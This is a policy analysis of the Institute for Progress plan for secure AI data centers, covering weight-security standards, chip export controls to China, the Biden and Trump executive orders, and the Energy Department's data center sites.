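Fist and Datta base their security target on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection for model weights from SL1 to SL5. According to their Institute for Progress essay, SL1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, SL4 withstands routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 plausibly withstands those organisations' most sophisticated attacks, with up to $1 billion behind a single operation. They set SL4 as an ambitious but attainable goal for the next generation of clusters, with plans to go higher later.

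In a March 2025 submission to the White House, the Institute for Progress wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL4, though one probably could within a few years. That judgement predates some of the largest sites now running, such as Abilene, which received its first chips in June 2025.

As a starting point, the third essay would require companies in the zones to meet existing federal standards:

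| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 (Department of Defense) | Contractors' sensitive unclassified data, against state-backed hackers and similar threats |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) | Access for each user only to what a task requires, with automated monitoring |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data |
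| Secure Software Development Framework and its AI supplement (National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) | Vulnerabilities in software and AI models |
| SP 800-171 (NIST) | Sensitive unclassified information |
| FIPS 140-3 (NIST) | Hardware that processes and protects sensitive data |

Fist and Datta call these a useful baseline, but incomplete and not well targeted. Several of them protect government information on ordinary computer systems. Data centers for classified work put confidentiality first and have never had to run AI clusters at full speed and scale. Some of the necessary technology was also missing in early 2025. Nvidia's newest chips could shield data during processing within one server rack, but not across a whole cluster. An attacker with physical access could also break into a chip or read information from its electromagnetic emissions.

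Companies can't close these gaps alone, so the essay asks the government to help directly:

- Intelligence agencies would advise builders and operators on threats, and the National Security Agency would help to test designs.
- A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would try the most sophisticated known methods on working data centers.
- The FBI and other agencies would screen people with access to sensitive hardware or information.
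- Officials would track and guard chip shipments and inspect devices before they enter a data center.
- National laboratories and the government's advanced research agencies would work on more secure hardware.

IFP's White House submission also proposes a pilot SL4 cluster that the Department of Defense would build and operate. A month later, Fist (2025) suggested to Congress that the Department of Energy could pilot secure data centers instead. Whichever department runs it, a pilot should probably come before the mandate, because neither the government nor the companies can know what the requirement would cost until someone has built an SL4 cluster.

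### Sabotage, delay and foreign researchers

ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider pointed out that good security makes sabotage more attractive to China. As long as China can steal American models, it has a reason to leave the data centers standing.

Fist agreed that defence against sabotage was worthwhile and conceded that thieves would probably get the models eventually, but he thought even a delay had value. He expected developers to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, which would give attackers fewer ways to reach the models. In the meantime, developers could use them for AI research and cyber defence. He admitted to "some hand-waving" in this theory.

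The delay might not have to be long. In his testimony, Fist estimated that the best models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were about eight months behind the American state of the art. If so, a Chinese lab that stole a model eight months after its completion would gain little. The argument is weaker once a company starts serving the model to customers, because the company then has to copy the weights to inference sites, many of them outside any zone.

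Schneider was most sceptical about screening. He said American labs need Chinese nationals, and that counterintelligence checks on every AI PhD would leave the country without an AI industry, though he thought there was some middle ground. IFP's own submission supports his premise, noting that most PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad and asking for easier visas. The essay would screen only people with access to sensitive hardware or information, but the researchers who train a model need that access. The effect on labs would depend largely on whether nationality alone would count against someone, which Fist and Datta leave open.

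### IFP's proposals for export controls

Guarding American models is less useful if China can train equally good ones on American chips. The series covers this problem only briefly. It mainly treats export controls as a risk for companies that build abroad, and it gives three examples. The 2022 controls focused on China, a 2023 update added 43 more countries, and the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 capped the number of chips many foreign data centers could receive.

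IFP made its proposals for the export controls themselves in separate work. The White House submission recommends "conditional" controls, which restrict chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse but exempt those with suitable security features. Tao Burga argues for this in more detail in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Burga argues that blanket bans across dozens of countries weaken American companies, but that regulators have few alternatives while they cannot tell where chips end up. An exemption would give manufacturers a commercial reason to add location checks. It would apply in allied and neutral countries but not in China or Russia, where buyers might defeat the features.

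The submission cites the example of an exception that let most foreign companies import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could have obtained 102,000 chips a year, as many as the largest clusters of the time contained. IFP proposes cutting the limit in suspected smuggling centres and restoring it only for chips with features such as location checks.

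IFP also wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the limits on exports to China. The H20 is much worse than the H100 at training but about 20% faster at inference, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. IFP proposed a memory bandwidth limit of two terabytes per second, above the 1.6 of the best Chinese chip and well below the H20's 4.0.

The most important proposal may be more funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. One shipment of smuggled chips was worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget, and location checks achieve little if its staff don't have time to follow up on the results.

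### The H200 decision

The Trump administration alternated between loosening and tightening the rules. It rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It blocked H20 sales to China that spring, then allowed them after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that China should depend on American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In the autumn President Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In December he approved sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous Hopper generation and almost six times as powerful as the H20.

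The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before the approval, compares how much computing power each country would gain from chips produced in 2026 under nine export scenarios. The scenarios vary Chinese demand and whether production for China would take capacity away from American orders. The analysis also assumes that China receives some smuggled Blackwells. For training, H200s provide about 70% as much computing power per dollar as Blackwells, so the analysis reduces Chinese purchases to match.

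The results also depend on number formats. Blackwells can calculate with four-bit numbers (FP4), which is faster but less precise than the eight-bit format (FP8) that Hoppers use. American companies would gain far more from a switch to FP4, because they have most of the Blackwells.

| Scenario | US lead with FP8 | US lead with FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
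| Unlimited H200 exports, best case for the US | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 exports, worst case for the US | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The summary gives 1.2 instead of 1.3 for the worst case. Foreign Affairs, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026), described the lead without exports as "more than ten times". An earlier companion analysis, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), found that B30A exports could have put China slightly ahead.

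These figures cover one year's new chips and exclude chips already installed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 and China had 14%, a lead of roughly five to one. Even a complete export ban would take time to widen that lead to twentyfold.

A BIS rule of 13 January 2026 limited sales to China by tying them to the number of chips that US customers buy. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the initial limit at 900,000 H200-equivalents. It also cites IFP's estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Hoppers a year. Buying the full 900,000 in one year would multiply China's new supply by 2.5 to 5 and cut a 21-fold American lead to between four- and eightfold. This is a large concession, though milder than the scenarios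 that drew the most attention. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had also argued that quantity matters, because exporting a few hundred thousand chips is a very different policy from exporting several million.

China might not buy that many. Its regulators had already banned imports of the H20, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* notes early signs that they might refuse the H200 as well. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

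### The case for selling

*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that the H200 is a good chip but not America's best. It also argues that China does not need H200s to compete, because it has a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a surplus of data centers. The claim that China does not need the chips is hard to reconcile with orders for two million of them. The surplus may well consist of buildings and older hardware.

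IFP argues that buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. It estimates that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% extra cost. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP also doubts that sales would slow Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

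The commercial argument is stronger. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) warns that strict controls cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But that argument assumes AI progress has plateaued, and AI has advanced too quickly in 2026 for that to be true. As a compromise, AI Frontiers proposes pegging the quality of exported chips to the best that China makes and aiming for a fixed American lead instead of the largest possible one.

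The forecast in the first essays bears on this dispute. China has more than enough electricity and land for every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while American developers struggle to get a gigawatt of power at one site. Selling H200s to China eases the chip shortage that holds it back. If memory and packaging are scarce, making those H200s also leaves fewer Blackwells for American data centers.

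### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centers abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found mixed signals from Washington, where in January the government reopened H200 sales while Congress considered restricting this kind of remote access. By April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced several export control bills, and the Chip Security Act was making its way through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations, whereas Burga would reward such checks.

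The Commerce Department acted first, issuing a rule in November that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, as Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reports. It took effect on 19 November, and data centers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

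The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned days earlier after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that Nvidia supplies (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into chip diversion.

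According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the 1.3 kW per GPU in Fist and Datta's appendix, that is over a million chips, or somewhat fewer if many are newer models that draw more power. The lead of 21 to 49 times given by IFP assumes no smuggling, so if the estimate is even roughly right, that lead was never achievable without much better enforcement.

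The new rule supports the series' warning about building abroad, because American firms' sites in Malaysia and Indonesia now depend on licences they did not need when the projects began.

### The Gulf and the democratic allies

Fist and Datta saw the Gulf states as the main competition for American sites because they had cheap fossil fuels and sovereign wealth funds that could pay the upfront costs. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as large as one Special Compute Zone. The Trump administration was supporting construction both at home and in the Gulf.

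Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data center in ten countries and found that the UAE had only a small advantage. A typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, and its lifetime value is about 3.5% higher than in the United States. These figures leave out the war with Iran. A short war would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States, and a long one 7.8% behind. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, the kind of attack that Schneider had worried about. The Gulf also has limited power. A 5 GW site running all year uses about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5% of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

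But the Carnegie paper argues that the United States cannot supply the world alone, because its grid is short of capacity and local opposition is growing. Customers abroad may also need nearby data centers for fast responses, and some countries' privacy laws require companies to process data domestically. The paper therefore recommends a loose coalition of democracies that would draw on Canadian hydropower, Australian solar power and European capital.

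The arguments about response times and privacy apply to inference, whereas the zones are for training, so a country could reasonably follow both plans. But following both would make security harder. A model run locally for customers in ten countries has its weights stored in all ten, and each site adds staff, suppliers and networks that a spy could exploit. US agencies would also need the host government's help to respond to an attack in Canada or Australia.

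## What US policymakers adopted and what they left out

In January 2025, President Biden issued an order offering companies federal land for AI data centers on condition that they protected their models, much as IFP proposed. In July, President Trump replaced it with an order that kept the offer of land and added faster permits but left out the security conditions.

### Biden's order of January 2025

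Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office and three weeks before IFP published its third essay. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the secretaries of defense and energy to find at least three sites each for "frontier AI data centers", which could train a model about as good as the best of its day. Private companies would lease the land and own what they built on it. The timetable was tight. The departments would choose developers by the end of June 2025, construction would begin by January 2026, and the sites would run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

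Each developer had to procure enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour. This is much stricter than matching a year's total, because surplus solar power at noon cannot count towards electricity used at night. "Clean" covered nuclear, geothermal, wind, solar and hydroelectric power, and power from gas plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. The developers would pay for the power plants, transmission lines and environmental reviews, and pay market rent for the land.

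The leases would also have carried security duties. A company would have had to:

- follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that covered everything on the site, including model weights
- agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing its models for national-security risks
- report its investors, and limit the involvement of any that the secretaries objected to
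- give the government access to its models for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates.

The Defense Department had a year to write further rules for protecting the computing hardware. All this closely matches the exchange IFP proposed, although the order left officials some discretion over the lease terms and the Commerce Department had yet to identify the security standards.

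In the third essay of the Institute for Progress series, Fist and Datta find three problems with the order. First, it opened federal land without a comprehensive plan for permits and had no tools for easing the shortage of gas turbines. Second, it insisted on clean power. Third, its security requirements were too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing the most important models.

The first criticism is mostly fair. Biden did order a general environmental review of AI data centers, which agencies could reuse for each site, and told departments to assign dedicated staff. But issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025 was only a goal, and agencies had no new legal means of reaching it.

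Fist and Datta slightly overstate the clean-power rule when they write that data centers had to run exclusively on clean energy, since gas with carbon capture also qualified. But they were right about the timing. Neither enhanced geothermal nor new reactors could have supplied a gigawatt site opening in 2027. Such a site would have needed a huge number of solar panels and batteries to run overnight.

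It is harder to tell how much of IFP's security advice policymakers adopted. The order's hardware rules would have required FedRAMP's high-impact standards, which IFP also lists among its baseline requirements. IFP differed more clearly in wanting the government to help companies directly with their security, which the lease terms did not offer.

### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

Fist and Datta asked the Trump administration for a new order that would close all three gaps. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It closed the gap on clean power completely by dropping the clean power requirement. Its list of equipment that qualifies for federal help includes gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not solar panels or wind turbines.

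A data center qualifies under the order if it adds more than 100 MW of demand, compared with the 5 GW minimum for a Special Compute Zone. Large factories that make equipment for data centers, including turbines and transformers, also qualify. Including factories is arguably a better response to the turbine shortage than the DPA priority orders that IFP wanted, because new factories increase supply. But factories take years to build, and the order does not mention the DPA.

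On permits, Trump directed agencies to list their existing categorical exclusions, so that other agencies could adopt them, and to write new ones for data center projects. He also extended the use of FAST-41, a program that gives large projects a public timetable and coordinated federal reviews. Wildlife agencies would assess the effects of common construction activities on endangered species once for the next ten years, rather than for each project. IFP had suggested national-security exemptions and emergency procedures, which would be faster than these ordinary legal tools if they survived in court.

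The order told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants and agreements to buy their output. It also presumes that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control, and so does not trigger a NEPA review. This could solve the problem of late reactor loans that Fist and Datta described. The reactor would still need its licence, but the loan might no longer have to wait for it. However, a court could reject the 50% threshold because it comes from the order, not from the exemption Congress wrote.

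The White House released America's AI Action Plan on the same day. About 30 of the plan's more than 100 recommended actions concern infrastructure, according to Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 2 Building American AI Infrastructure*. Several repeat provisions of the order. These include new categorical exclusions, the adoption of other agencies' exclusions and wider use of FAST-41, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

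### Security after the revocation

Order 14318 does not replace the security terms in Biden's leases. It does not mention model weights, security standards for AI developers or tests of their models. National security appears mainly as a reason to help a project, and a project that "protects national security" can qualify regardless of size. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", but these protect the base and its mission. The Defense Department's duty to write rules on computing hardware ended about six months before the January 2026 deadline.

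The Action Plan calls for "security guardrails" on AI infrastructure. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* welcomes them and explains that they are meant to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the computing supply chain. This would make it harder to plant a compromised device in a data center, but would do little to stop a hacker from copying model weights from American-made servers or an employee from selling them.

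The plan also proposes high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and a center for sharing information about threats, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025). The data centers resemble the secure pilot cluster that IFP wanted the Defense Department to build. Neither proposal places a duty on companies that train commercial models, and the plan as a whole isn't binding on agencies or companies, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* points out.

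So a company can now receive federal land, faster permits and perhaps federal money without promising to protect its models. DOE could still write security terms into individual leases, but neither the order nor the plan requires it to. The practical loss has been small so far because Biden's conditions applied only to federal sites, and none of those has an AI data center running under the program. The loss will matter more if the projects now planned for DOE land open and are used to train leading models.

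### The Energy Department's sites

In July 2025 DOE selected four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The biggest plan came later and is for a fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW | First 800 MW in 2028, last in 2032 |
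| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW | Completion in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 2 GW of on-site generation | Lease under negotiation in July 2026 |

Portsmouth is the only one of these as large as a Special Compute Zone. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years, according to Forster's (2026) *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. The existing grid will supply most of the power for the first 800 MW. For the rest, SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 GW of gas plants and over $4 billion on transmission lines.

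Fist and Datta identified the risk that a gas plant loses its customer before it has paid for itself. The 20-year lease reduces that risk as long as OpenAI can keep paying. Nvidia is supporting the project's credit and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

It is unclear how much of this project will be on federal land. The long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination at the former plant is still under way, and SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. Forster reports that the first buildings leased to OpenAI may go there. If they do, security terms in a federal lease might not cover them. Even Biden's order would have left this gap, because it attached its main conditions to federal sites.

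Officials and executives held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, and SB Energy planned to start construction in October. That month an assistant energy secretary was promoting what could become the world's largest data center, Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. But on 27 October, when new state filings showed plans for six data center buildings and a large gas plant, Salley (2026) still described the campus as proposed in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*.

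Paducah has a firmer power plan but a slower schedule. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes 2 GW of new gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, all privately funded. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement when DOE announced the project in July. In the announcement, DOE promises jobs, cheaper electricity and energy security but mentions no conditions for protecting AI models. At Savannah River, DOE's nuclear security agency has chosen Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases (World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026)).

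In October 2025, DOE asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge totalling 245 acres, part of which belongs to a national historical park. By August 2026 it was turning down the proposals it had received, at least for now, so that it could finish and sign the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman gave no other reason. If DOE cannot handle a third set of leases, its own capacity is limiting the program, which would fit the loss of permitting staff across the government. Idaho appears to have no data center developer yet.

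Little evidence so far suggests that federal land saves time. Portsmouth's first phase might be built almost as fast as the largest private sites, which took under two years, but it will rely on the existing grid and perhaps on private land. Paducah's developers expect to finish about six years after DOE selected the site.

### Objections to the federal projects

Critics of the Portsmouth plan doubt that anyone should build a 9 GW gas plant. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts see more potential pitfalls than promise in the project, a partnership between the United States and Japan. An efficient gas plant emits around 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 9 GW running all year would emit about 30 million tonnes. Biden's order would have ruled out such a supply unless the plants captured 90% of their carbon dioxide.

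The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group in Knoxville, wants a national 18-month pause on data centers while governments write rules on pollution, cost, risk and transparency. Two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, though Pounds notes that these do not apply in the city. Other opponents worry that households will pay for new power lines or that cooling will use too much water.

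The developers have answers to some of this. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new lines at Portsmouth. It also says the cooling system will recirculate its water, so the site should need about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Both companies have also pledged $40 million to local projects.

The promise on grid costs is valuable, but it covers only the wires. The first 800 MW will also add to demand for power from existing plants, which can raise electricity prices for everyone. New gas plants should ease the pressure on prices later, if they open on time.

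DOE goes further at Paducah and says the project will help lower bills because it will have more generation and storage than the campus needs. But 2 GW of gas for a 1.8 GW campus leaves only 0.2 GW to spare, and maintenance on one large unit could use that up. The batteries could supply the grid during short peaks, but they have to be charged first. Whether customers gain will depend largely on the terms Kentucky's regulator approves.

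### The proposal compared with the policy

| IFP's proposal | Federal policy since July 2025 |
|---|---|
| A czar for AI data centers | No such post in Order 14318, which divides the work among several departments |
| A review of land for zones of at least 5 GW | Partly adopted: departments offer land, but there are no zones and the threshold is 100 MW |
| The DPA for scarce equipment and faster permits | Not in the order, though factories for turbines and transformers qualify for other help |
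| New categorical exclusions | Adopted as an instruction to agencies |
| Loans that share early risks | Partly adopted: a Commerce initiative, an easier NEPA test, and a DOE loan program that Congress extended to 2028 |
| Security conditions in return for help | Dropped |

Outside the order, the administration has kept using the DPA for energy projects, including a gas pipeline.

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (2025) sent the White House a five-step version of the Special Compute Zones plan for use in the AI Action Plan, and Fist testified to Congress the following month. The submission allows the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so the lack of credit to IFP in the final documents is weak evidence of whether IFP influenced them.

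The closest match is on categorical exclusions. IFP recommended that agencies adopt one another's, and both the order and the Action Plan include this. But Congress had created that option in 2023, and any lawyer working on data center permits could have suggested it. Other organisations were asking for similar help. In November 2024, OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, and in March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to aim for 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027.

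Biden's order resembles IFP's plan more closely than Trump's does because it included the security conditions. The second essay came out less than three months earlier, so it could have influenced Biden's order, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. The order also cites a national security memorandum on AI that Biden issued on 24 October 2024, one day after that essay, so the White House was already working on AI and national security before the essay appeared. IFP's most distinctive proposal was to offer speed in exchange for security, and Trump's order removed the existing version of that exchange. Any influence IFP had in July 2025 was probably on measures that AI companies also wanted.
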